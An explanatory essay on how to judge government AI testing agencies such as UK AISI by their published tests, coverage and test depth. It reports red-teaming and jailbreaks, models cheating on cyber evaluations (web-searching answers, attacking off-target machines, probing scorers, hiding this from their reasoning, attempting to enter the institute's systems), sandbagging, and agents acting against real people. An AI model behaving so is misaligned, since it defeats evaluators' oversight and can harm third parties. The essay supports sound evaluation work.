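# Judging governments' ability to test frontier AI models by what they produce

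## What does it mean to judge a testing agency by its outputs?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. These models can write software, answer questions about biology and carry out tasks on a computer. Which models count as frontier changes as developers, the companies that train and release them, bring out stronger ones. Since 2023, several governments have set up agencies to test frontier models. People can judge an agency by what it produces, though they usually start with its staff and budget. To judge it by its outputs, they need to know what the tests are, who runs them, and what an agency must have before it can produce anything.

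### Why governments test frontier models

Britain acted first. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of three leading AI developers at 10 Downing Street: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that they told him AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them, with large consequences for government, jobs and national security. That November, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park, he announced a state testing institute, now called the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI.

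Three months later, *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (AISI, 2024) listed the risks that worried the institute. Models might help people carry out chemical, biological or cyber attacks, or harm individuals and society, for instance through biased advice. Systems that act on their own online might copy themselves or deceive people, and developers' safeguards might fail. UK AISI hoped its tests would give early warning of these risks. Ilott and Leung, the institute's director and chief technology officer, wrote in *Our First Year*, a review of its work up to November 2024, that the results give governments an empirical basis for deciding whether, when and how to step in.

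An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), compared AI testing to car crash tests. The American road safety agency runs cars with dummies inside into walls, shares the data and then sets national standards. Most AI testing agencies only run the tests. In 2024, UK AISI described itself as a secondary check and not a regulator, left release decisions to the developers, and said it did not aim to call any system "safe". Ilott and Leung were just as firm that its tests are not government safety certificates.

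### Four kinds of test

The quickest method is an automated question set, in which testers put hundreds of questions to a model and software scores the answers. In one early exercise, UK AISI's researchers found that accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% across a series of models between 2021 and 2023. The institute calls such tests broad but shallow, and uses them to decide which areas to test in more depth.

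In red-teaming, experts in a field probe a model to find out what dangerous help it can give, and they attack its safeguards, the measures meant to make it refuse harmful requests. A trick that gets past the safeguards is called a jailbreak. Before the Bletchley summit, the institute worked on this with the British company Faculty AI. Basic prompting immediately broke the safeguards of the models they tried, and more sophisticated jailbreaks took a couple of hours.

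An uplift study measures how much a model helps a person. Ilott and Leung liken it to a randomised controlled trial: people who stand in for likely users, such as novices or computer science undergraduates, attempt a potentially harmful task with AI, and the testers measure whether it gives them a boost. Everything depends on the comparison with people who lack the model. The institute's early cyber study, with the security company Trail of Bits, had no such comparison. Experts scored models on the separate steps of an attack, so the finding that models might speed up a novice on a limited number of tasks rested on the experts' judgement. Methods are still unsettled. In November 2026 the US centre put out draft guidance on these studies, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and invited comments until February 2027. ("SI" is the US government's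 new abbreviation for AI.)

The last kind covers models working as agents, which plan, use tools such as web browsers and take many steps with little supervision. For the Bletchley summit, the research organisation METR showed officials an agent that it had told to steal a volunteer student's login details. The agent made a plan, researched the student accurately and drafted a convincing email, but failed to finish setting up an email account to send it from or to build the fake university website it needed. Agents have improved greatly since, as a December 2026 test described later shows.

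### Who does the testing

UK AISI is a directorate of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, growing out of a taskforce that the government had set up earlier that year, and took its present name on 14 February 2025. It has no legal power over developers. Ilott and Leung reported in 2024 that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it still depends on the companies' goodwill and cannot compel them to share a model.

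The American centre has had three names. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025, under President Trump, it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). That date comes from EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an unofficial wiki. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "super intelligence", and that autumn the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The order still confuses some agencies, according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

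The centre's work changed less than its name. Its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists duties that include voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified tests for risks such as cyber attacks and biological weapons, and assessments of "adversary" systems, which may contain backdoors. Like its British counterpart, the centre has to ask developers for access to unreleased models.

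The European Commission launched the EU AI Office in May 2024 and gave it the job of enforcing the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, which includes rules for advanced models. Later that year, the Brussels think tank CFG compared the new agencies in *The global AI safety institute network, explained*. The AI Office was the only one with regulatory powers, and CFG doubted that combining these with the duties of a safety institute would work well. Enforcing rules against companies may make it harder for the office to win the trust that voluntary testing depends on, and the Commission had given it the safety institute duties as an afterthought.

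Other countries followed with their own bodies. Singapore gave the role to its existing Digital Trust Centre, Japan placed its institute under a technology promotion agency, and France paired its national computer science institute with a metrology laboratory. Ten such bodies had joined an international network by its first meeting in November 2024. The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is a forum for agreeing on methods. UK AISI reported that members met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue working out good practice in testing.

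### From inputs to outcomes

An agency's inputs are the staff, money and computing power it receives. Its activities are the work it does with them. Its outputs are what that work produces, such as finished tests, reports, software and papers. Its outcomes are the changes in the world that result.

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published the results of its hardest hacking test so far in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network built to be attacked safely. The inputs were the institute's engineers, versions of the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, the computing power to run them, and advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency.

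The activities were building the network and having models attack it. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier range, a small company network with weak defences. Zero Energy has stronger security, and its builders did not plant a way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, which for GPT-6.2 Astra meant all 12 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The outputs were a blog post and a longer paper. They include the caveat that, because the safeguards were off, the results do not show what a member of the public could get the models to do.

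Outcomes began to appear almost at once. The NCSC issued its own warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), and told organisations to reassess their resilience. But the outcome that matters in the end is whether hospitals, water companies and other organisations tighten their defences, and nobody could know that within days.

That delay is one reason to look at outputs even though people care about outcomes. The other is that outcomes are harder to attribute. A company that secures its network in 2027 may do so because of Zero Energy, because its insurer insisted, or because someone broke in, whereas the test report is clearly UK AISI's work.

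### Capability, access and permission

An agency's capability is what its people and equipment could do if they had access to a model and were free to work. Observers want to measure this capability but cannot see it directly. Outputs show it only when the agency has access to the model and permission to publish what it finds.

A testing agency can suddenly lose access to models without becoming less able to test them. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, Politico reported in September 2026 that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days. On 12 October, the British government announced in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models. The ability of the institute's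 scientists had presumably not changed during the interruption.

Open-weight models are the exception, since anyone can download their trained parameters and test them without the developer's agreement. The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026, so CAISI could assess it this way.

Testing agencies differ in how much they can publish. UK AISI said from the start that it would release only some of its results and keep the details of its methods confidential, partly because results can contain sensitive material and partly to prevent anyone from using the details to manipulate the tests. By November 2026 the American centre had stopped making its reports on models public, according to ABC News, though it still issues guidance such as the draft on uplift studies.

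An agency can produce outputs without the legal power to demand access to models. UK AISI tested 16 models in its first year, relying only on developers' goodwill. Legal power can replace goodwill as the source of access, but it doesn't help an agency whose staff don't know how to test the models.

An agency that publishes a competent test of an unreleased model must have had capability, access and permission. If it publishes nothing, at least one of these was missing, but an observer can't tell which from the silence alone. The conditions also affect each other. Some developers told CFG that they chose to work with the British institute because it did the best work, which suggests that capability can help an agency get access. CFG calls this evidence anecdotal.

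### Looking past headcounts

Budgets and staff lists are easy to find and compare, and for a new agency there may be nothing else. CFG's comparison in 2024 relied on them for that reason. It counted against the EU AI Office its failure to hire a head for its AI safety unit more than 104 days after launch, while UK AISI had listed its senior recruits in a progress report by day 81. But new staff still have to build the tests, obtain the model, get the best performance out of it and finish before the developer releases it, and a fully staffed agency can fail at any of these. Two agencies with the same budget may also spend it on quite different things, and only one of them may be testing models at all. The chair of UK AISI made the same distinction between capacity and output in AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), listing recruits, advisers and partnerships under "First, we built state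 capacity" and test results, a software platform and an international survey of the science under "and now we ship".

Four kinds of output are open to inspection:

- Published test reports, such as the one on Zero Energy. They set out which models an agency tested, how, and what it found.
- Tests finished in time. A pre-deployment test is one that an agency carries out before the developer releases the model. The British and American institutes published joint tests of this kind on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 a month later. The questions here are how many of the models that matter an agency reaches before release, and how thoroughly it examines each one.
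- Evaluation software that an agency gives away. The main example is Inspect, the platform on which UK AISI builds and runs its tests, which it made free for anyone to use in spring 2024. It has since added other tools, among them Inspect Scout, for analysing the transcripts that tests leave behind.
- Research papers. UK AISI has published on subjects from jailbreaks to the ways chatbots persuade people, and the persuasion study appeared in the journal *Science* in December 2025.

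## What does a published test report prove about the agency that wrote it?

A published report on an unreleased model shows that the agency had access to the model and permission to publish. How much skill it proves depends on how specific its results are. Almost anyone could write that a model did well on hacking tests. A report that one version of a model broke into a simulated network in 11 out of 12 attempts, and that a technical fault ended the other, is stronger evidence because several people could tell if it were false. The developer knows what it supplied and when, other testers can try the same model, and many users will find out what it can do once it goes on sale.

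### A checklist for reading a report

Eight details in a test report provide most of the evidence about the agency that wrote it. Readers can better judge each detail by asking who could contradict it and what the agency must have done to know it.

- The exact model version and the dates of testing. Developers keep changing a model until release, so a score belongs to one version. The developer can object in public if an agency gets the version wrong.
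- The access the agency had. Readers need to know whether the safeguards were on, whether the testers could see the model's reasoning, and whether the model could reach the internet. The developer has to grant much of this access, so it also knows if an agency exaggerates.
- The tasks. An agency that built its own tasks has to describe something that works, and specialists can judge whether the description makes sense. If every model passes or every model fails, the agency pitched the difficulty badly.
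- Elicitation, which means the effort to draw out the best performance a model is capable of. It includes the prompts, the tools and the time and computing power the model may use. A careless tester gets a low score and may mistake it for a reassuring one. UK AISI showed in mid-2026 that raising the cap on computing changes the capability that testers measure. Anyone who tries harder with the same model can expose a weak effort.
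- Baselines. A score means little until it sits beside the score of another model, or of a person, on the same tasks. Human baselines are expensive because the agency has to find skilled people and give them the time. Earlier models are cheaper, and since other testers have usually measured them too, an odd result stands out.
- The number of runs and the uncertainty. The same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. An agency that gives its counts lets readers do the statistics themselves.
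- Checks for invalid runs. A broken task, a crashed server or a model that takes a forbidden shortcut can each produce a false score. To describe such failures in any detail, somebody must have read the transcripts.
- Stated limits. General caveats cost nothing to write. A specific one, such as which security feature the testers had to switch off, comes from people who understand their own set-up, and it hands critics an argument.

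A government agency is more likely to run a weak test without realising it than to commit fraud, and those details would show the weakness. A determined fraud could still get around all eight.

### The joint reports of 2024

Governments began publishing reports on single named models in late 2024, when the British and American institutes released the two joint evaluations mentioned earlier, on 19 November and 18 December. They tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in four areas: biology, cyber attacks, software and AI development, and how well its safeguards held up. They tested OpenAI's o1 in all of these areas except safeguards.

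Each institute ran its own tests, and both compared the new model with earlier ones. On 40 public hacking exercises, for example, o1 solved 18 (45%) and the best comparison model solved 14 (35%), a gap that could easily be luck.

In both reports, the institutes wrote that they had worked with limited time and resources, and that longer testing might have widened the findings and changed the conclusions. This was honest, but it gave readers no estimate of how far off the scores might be. By the checklist, the 2024 reports were strong on versions, tasks and comparison models, and weaker on showing how much a better effort would have added. Joint authorship helped because either agency could notice if the other's results made no sense. The institutes published another joint assessment in July 2026, of a model called Kimi K3, and still titled it "preliminary".

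### Reading the Zero Energy report against the checklist

UK AISI's report of 1 December 2026 on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, gives an outsider far more evidence about the agency. It is also recent enough that the models it covers are among the strongest in public use.

The version tested, the dates and the access conditions are all clear. Constantin reports that the institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI published the system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests, on 17 November. OpenAI confirmed to The Guardian that the institute had tested a pre-deployment version, and said it had tightened the safeguards for launch. The test ran with the cyber safeguards off and no internet connection at any point.

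The dates also imply that the institute had more than one run going at a time, presumably on separate copies of the network. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took about 15 hours or longer, and the quickest took more than five, so together they took more than 120 hours, while four days is only 96.

The design is described more fully than those of most test tasks. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the technical paper behind the announcement, the aim was to find out whether models can discover and use a way into a company network whose design had been reviewed by experts. The fictional company does sensitive commercial research, and its network has separate parts for corporate work, management and research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists some of the network's protections, including encrypted or signed internal traffic and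 automated protection on the machines. The models began with a connection to the network but no login details. The institute gave them one objective, to gain administrative control of the research part, and no hints about how.

The design also separated the models, since both Astra models got in every time and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6 Astra's total was 11 runs because an unrelated infrastructure fault ended its twelfth, which the institute disclosed. The two Astra models differed only in effort. Zorz reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, cost $168 and used 73.1 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. The median GPT-6 Astra run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

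GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but its true success rate could be below 100%. A model with a true rate of 78% would still succeed twelve times in a row about one time in twenty (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). So the result points to a true rate above about 78%, and GPT-6 Astra's 11 out of 11 points to one above about 76%. Those figures apply only to Zero Energy. The larger uncertainty is how results would vary between companies' networks, and repeating a test on one network reveals very little about that.

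Elicitation matters more for interpreting failures than successes. A successful break-in shows that the model is capable of it, and better elicitation could only have made it faster or cheaper. A model that fails may just have needed more help. UK AISI acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, and called the results "a floor, not a ceiling". The size of the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to its successors is therefore a little uncertain, though the successors do seem more capable.

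The human baseline is weak. UK AISI estimated that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete the attack in its earlier range, The Last Ones, which has 32 steps across about 20 machines. For Zero Energy, the main comparison is with other models. Thesis9 points out that some press coverage compared the model's best time for passing the test, 5 hours 18 minutes, with the five months people had spent building the network. The institute judges Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but admits that it can't say precisely how much harder.

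A setup error in the network's router gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute had intended. They still had no login details, but in effect they started as attackers who already had a foothold. The institute disclosed the error itself and plans to test starting with and without a foothold separately in the next version of the range.

Because of the mistake, the test can't show how well the models would do from fully outside the network. But they still had to get from their foothold to control of the research part, through defences that no one had deliberately weakened for them. The comparison between models is probably still valid too, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same head start and failed. A scoring program would have recorded the same successes with or without the error, so readers know about it only because the testers examined the conditions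 behind the score and chose to report what they found.

The remaining limits come from the test network. It had no security team watching and responding, so the results can't show whether a model would avoid detection or do real damage to a live company. It was small and had no cloud services or real users, which the institute itself called unusual today. The machines got no security updates from September 2026 onwards, and the testers had to turn off one group of Windows protections that worked badly with the simulation software.

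These limits bear on the report's most consequential claim, UK AISI's conclusion that its results support OpenAI's earlier rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for hacking. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model is Critical if, given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target. Whether the results support the rating depends on how hardened the target has to be. Zero Energy is much better defended than the institute's earlier ranges, but a critic could fairly object that a real target of that value would have people monitoring it and all its protections turned on.

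The report shows that UK AISI could test an unreleased model in four days, on a network good enough to distinguish one generation of models from the next, and could list the weaknesses of its own test. It also shows that the institute misjudged the test's difficulty. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote on X. The range took five months to build, and two models solved it the first time the institute used it. For models at least that strong, it can now measure only speed and cost.

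### Catching models that cheat

A model can also reach the right answer by breaking the rules. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* described attempts to cheat in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations. In these tests, a model has to hack a simulated system, within set limits, to find a hidden string of letters and numbers. The institute counts it as cheating when a model takes a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or forbidden by the rules. Some models searched the web for the solution. Others attacked machines that were not the target, or probed the scoring software to see if it revealed the answer.

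Every model cheated in a minority of its runs. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates over 475 runs each: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. More capable models did not cheat more often. The institute thinks the rate depends largely on how each developer trains its models.

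These figures count attempts, whether or not they worked. GPT-5.4's rate comes to 67 runs, according to The Decoder. If all 67 had succeeded unnoticed, up to 14 percentage points of the model's score would have been false, more than the gap between o1 and its nearest rival in 2024.

For every capability evaluation it publishes, UK AISI has staff read transcripts by hand to make sure that cheating has not inflated the result. For this study it also built a language-model monitor that reads everything the tested model wrote and did and flags suspect actions. The team revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on examples of cheating that people had already found, to estimate how many it misses. Because it misses some, the institute treats the published cheating rates as minimums.

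Two easier checks turned out to be unreliable. When the testers asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. Models also often cheated without mentioning it in their chain of thought, the working a model writes out as it goes. In some cases a model considered whether a step would be cheating and then took it. The institute could not fully check the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because it lacked complete access to it, which is a good example of why a report should describe the testers' access.

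Catching models that cheat is some of the better evidence that an agency knows how to test, because a tester who only collects scores would never find them. Other skilled testers have met the same problem. UK AISI notes that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, the research organisation that demonstrated an agent before the Bletchley summit. But the cheating an agency catches is little evidence of how much it misses. UK AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated its way into a published result undetected, and outsiders have to take that largely on trust. The institute also expects its methods to become less effective as models improve.

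Models might also distort a test by deliberately doing worse than they can, which testers call sandbagging. A monitor that looks for forbidden shortcuts would not detect this. In December 2025, UK AISI published a comparison of ten methods for detecting sandbagging. In April 2026, it found that an agent inside one of its closed test environments could work out the institute's name, so a model may well be able to tell who is testing it.

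The cheating study revealed another mistake. The institute had accidentally made one task impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own test systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but the institute admitted that it could have worked against a less secure system.

Later, in a more serious incident, AI agents took prolonged, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developer's filters for the test. It notified GitHub, the software platform involved, and then published an account. On 1 October it described the security changes it had made since. The checklist would not have identified any of these problems, because its eight items cover how well an agency measures a model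 but not how safely it runs the tests.

These disclosures make it hard to rank agencies by their mistakes. Counting errors would put UK AISI behind an agency that has admitted none, although that agency may only have looked less carefully. An agency's response to an error is easier to judge. Zero Energy ran with no internet connection.

### Named models and general trends

UK AISI has also published results without naming the models. In its first technical post on test results, in May 2024, it called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow, according to Longterm Wiki, an unofficial site. Readers could compare the five models' results with each other but not with another tester's, and no developer had to answer for a bad score.

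The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which UK AISI published in December 2025, draws on two years of evaluations. Its main findings are about models in general. In 2023 they could do cyber tasks suited to an apprentice with less than a year's experience, and in 2025 they began completing tasks that usually require ten or more years. Their success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%. The report's main charts show only the best score so far in each subject, so their lines can never fall, and readers can't see how much the models that didn't set a record varied.

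Outsiders can find little to contradict in a report that doesn't name the models it tested. A developer can't dispute a finding that refers only to "models", and another tester can't rerun the tests. Readers can still compare the trend with other evidence. For instance, the report used outside data to put the lag between open-weight models and the leading closed ones at four to eight months. The institute's own tests of cyber skills, published in July 2026 with the models named, put the lag at four to seven months.

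A general report on trends across models shows that an agency can sustain its testing, which a report on a single named model can't show. To plot a trend over two years, the agency has to keep testing new models on comparable tasks through changes of staff and ministers. A general report can also include results that would be too sensitive to publish one model at a time, such as the finding that models now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work in chemistry and biology.

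A report that names the model exposes the agency to much more checking, because others can test the same model. UK AISI and the security company Irregular both tested GPT-6 Astra and, using different tasks, found a sharp increase in ability over GPT-5.6 Sol. For example, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a rise from 85% to 100% on exercises in finding and exploiting software flaws. But Irregular also found that the model did not successfully attack fully hardened targets, whereas UK AISI watched it take over a network that the institute calls hardened.

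The two findings may not conflict. Irregular may use a stricter standard for "fully hardened" than Zero Energy, whose test involved missing updates and an accidental head start. Irregular also saw almost no progress at evasion, or avoiding detection (52%, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol), and Zero Energy had no security team to evade. Without a closer comparison of the two sets of targets, outsiders can't say which account is nearer the truth. But readers can see that there is a question to settle, which they couldn't have seen if UK AISI had used a code name like Purple for the model. The agreement between the two is slightly weaker evidence than it would be from unconnected groups, because Irregular and UK AISI have done research together.

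### Could a good report just be good writing?

A sceptic could say that judging an agency by its reports rewards presentation. UK AISI has an interest in impressing ministers, who fund it, and developers, who decide whether to give it access to their models. A team that writes well could produce a long section on limitations even if its tests were poor.

The objection has some force against the parts of a report that rest on description alone, such as caveats and general assurances that the testers made every reasonable effort at elicitation. A reader should give these little weight unless they change what the result means. The router error reported in Zero Energy does, because it rules out the claim that the models got in from outside. An editor who only wanted to impress would have had good reason to leave it out.

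Good writing helps much less with the other items. A skilled writer can't make OpenAI confirm which version it supplied, or make one model fail a test that its successors pass every time. Someone who hasn't read the transcripts also can't describe in detail how models cheat, however well they write.

Selection is a harder problem, because UK AISI chooses which results to release. A few excellent reports show what the agency can do at its best but not what it usually does, since it may also have run a larger number of hurried tests that nobody outside has seen. Confidentiality also often prevents outsiders from repeating a test exactly, so they have to rely on indirect checks like the comparison with Irregular.

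A report may also reflect skill that the agency hired. The security company SpecterOps helped to build Zero Energy, and the NCSC helped review the design. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a page advertising its services, includes a note from the institute thanking the company for designing and building earlier ranges. The report should still reassure a minister who wants to know whether the government can get a model tested well, because knowing whom to hire and what to ask for is part of the job. It doesn't show whether the institute could build the next range alone.

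## How many models does an agency test before release, and how thoroughly?

A few good reports can't show how often an agency gets to test models, but the British and American agencies have each published a total. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute tested more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, up to December 2025. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that the American centre, then still called CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations. The totals aren't directly comparable because AISI counted systems and CAISI counted evaluations.

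### Two totals that don't compare

UK AISI counted systems, while CAISI counted evaluations. One system can go through several evaluations if testers examine more than one version of it. For example, UK AISI tested two successive versions of Claude Mythos Preview (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*), which presumably count as one system but two evaluations. The number of evaluations might be higher still if an agency counts its biology and hacking tests separately, and NIST doesn't explain what it counts as one evaluation. Twenty models with two evaluations each would be enough to reach 40.

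The totals also mix tests from before and after release, and CAISI's includes some models that developers still hadn't released. UK AISI's covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. The institute only started work in November 2023, so it must have tested the oldest of them after release. It had access before release "in some cases", but neither agency says how many models it tested before release. Some tests probably appear in both totals, such as the joint ones on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

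The biggest gap in the data is the number of models that an agency could have tested. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at UK AISI, list 12 models that OpenAI and Anthropic alone released between April 2025 and April 2026. Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies released more. UK AISI counted 16 models tested after its first year and a total of more than 30 after its second, or about 15 a year. That could be most of the models that mattered or less than half of them, depending on which releases are included.

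Outsiders can't work out the totals from published reports either. Until the end of 2025, AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

### Coverage as a fraction

Coverage is the share of qualifying model releases that an agency tested. Three measures together say much more than a total does:

- Coverage = releases the agency tested at any time ÷ all qualifying releases
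- Pre-release coverage = releases the agency tested before release ÷ all qualifying releases
- Release window = release date − the date the agency first had access to the finished or nearly finished model

Each model has its own release window, measured in days, so the median is a fair summary for an agency. The window is zero if the agency first sees the model on release day.

Deciding which releases qualify is the hard part. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which UK AISI wrote when it was still the AI Safety Institute, describes the institute's own rule. It concentrated on systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using the computing power used in training as a rough guide, and acknowledged that this could miss other risky systems. It also suggested retesting a model after a major update or when it gains new tools, which could put one model in the denominator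 several times.

The way developers release models also complicates the count. In September 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted customers. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as the same model with looser safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. An agency could reasonably count them as one release or two.

An example with invented numbers shows how much these choices matter. Suppose developers release 12 models in a year. An agency tests four of them before release, spending at least ten working days on each. It gets access to another three less than a week before release and runs quick checks. It tests two only after release and never tests the last three, which are minor updates.

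| What counts as a test | Which releases qualify | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any test, at any time | All 12 | 9 ÷ 12 | 75% |
| Any test before release | All 12 | 7 ÷ 12 | 58% |
| Ten working days or more before release | All 12 | 4 ÷ 12 | 33% |
| Any test, at any time | The 9 major ones | 9 ÷ 9 | 100% |
| Any test before release | The 9 major ones | 7 ÷ 9 | 78% |

All five results describe the same year's work. The agency's press office could truthfully say that it had tested every major model, while a critic could just as truthfully say that two thirds of the year's models were released without a proper test beforehand. If the agency had looked at two versions of each of the seven models it saw early, it could also report 16 evaluations, more than the number of models released.

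The solution is to set the rule for which releases count before the year starts, then publish the names of those that qualify. A coverage percentage would still give every release equal weight. An agency that tests 11 of 12 models has 92% coverage even if the one it missed was the most capable, and so probably the most important to test.

### What the public record for 2026 contains

No government publishes a list of the models it tests before release. In January 2026, a member of the British Parliament asked in a written question whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested". He cited commercial and security sensitivities, and added that the institute aims to publish results where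 it can (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The commercial reason has some force, because if the government confirmed that it was testing a company's next model, rivals would learn that a release was near. But that reason no longer applies after the release, and a list of last year's tests would not reveal any unreleased products. Such a list might embarrass companies that had refused access, which is awkward for an institute that relies on their goodwill.

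Ministers generally decline to comment, but officials will mention a test when it helps their case, so the tests they mention aren't a fair sample. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, though American organisations had it. When asked about this for ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release a week earlier.

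Outsiders therefore have to piece the record together from agencies' posts and papers, developers' statements and news stories. The table does this for nine notable releases of 2026. A blank cell means the fact is unknown, not that no test took place.

| Model | Released | Who tested it | Before release? | Dates or length | Where stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | UK AISI | | | McFadyen and colleagues |
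| Claude Mythos Preview | April | UK AISI (two versions) | | | McFadyen and colleagues |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | UK AISI | | Late July, after release | ITPro |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | June | CAISI | No | | CAISI's assessment |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | | | | |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July | UK AISI and CAISI together | | July | AISI |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September | US organisations, not UK AISI | Yes, in the US | | ITPro |
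| GPT-6 Astra | | UK AISI | Yes | About the start of September | ITPro |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | UK AISI | Yes | Four days, 10–13 November | Constantin |

UK AISI is confirmed to have tested two of the nine models before release (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra) and not to have tested one (Mythos 5.1). Whether it tested the other six is unknown, so its pre-release coverage is between 22% (2 of 9) and 89% (8 of 9). The length of the test is known for only one of the nine models.

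ITPro reported that Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that the institute had not tested before release. If that is right, the institute also tested Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 before release, and the lower limit of that range rises to 5 ÷ 9, or 56%. But the report is weak evidence for three more tests. The claim is a passing remark in a news story, and ITPro's example is that the institute had Mythos 5 at its launch in April, when the model Anthropic launched that month was Mythos Preview.

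An annual percentage would also hide when the gaps occurred. On 25 September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that neither company would give the institute its new models, and that this was Anthropic's second refusal in a month. Access resumed in October. Two or three misses within a few weeks, while models were improving fast, worry a government more than the same number spread over a year.

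The "yes" beside GPT-6 Astra also needs qualifying. UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the summer incident in which test agents acted against real people, and resumed most of its work only at the end of September, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The early test of GPT-6 Astra seems to have fallen inside that pause, so it presumably left out the most dangerous hacking tests, even though OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for hacking. AISI did put the model through Zero Energy, but published those results only in December.

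### Depth: access and subjects

A quick check and a month of work count equally toward coverage. Depth, or how thorough a test is, has four parts: the access testers get, the subjects they cover, the expert time they spend and the computing budget they allow the model.

Testers with the shallowest access send requests through the ordinary customer interface, with all the safeguards on. If the model refuses a request, the refusal doesn't show whether it could have done the task. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that limits on the number of requests can also leave testers with too few results for sound statistics.

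The next level of access is to a version without the safeguards. The developer can supply a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse requests, and can switch off the filters that scan requests and answers, so that testers can measure the model's underlying ability. NIST says developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, and UK AISI had the same kind of access for Zero Energy. Charnock and colleagues still call this black-box access, because testers see only the model's inputs and outputs.

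With grey-box access, testers can see some of the model's inner workings or fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. They might see the probability the model gives to each possible next word, which lets them estimate how often it would produce a rare, dangerous answer without asking it thousands of times. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed.

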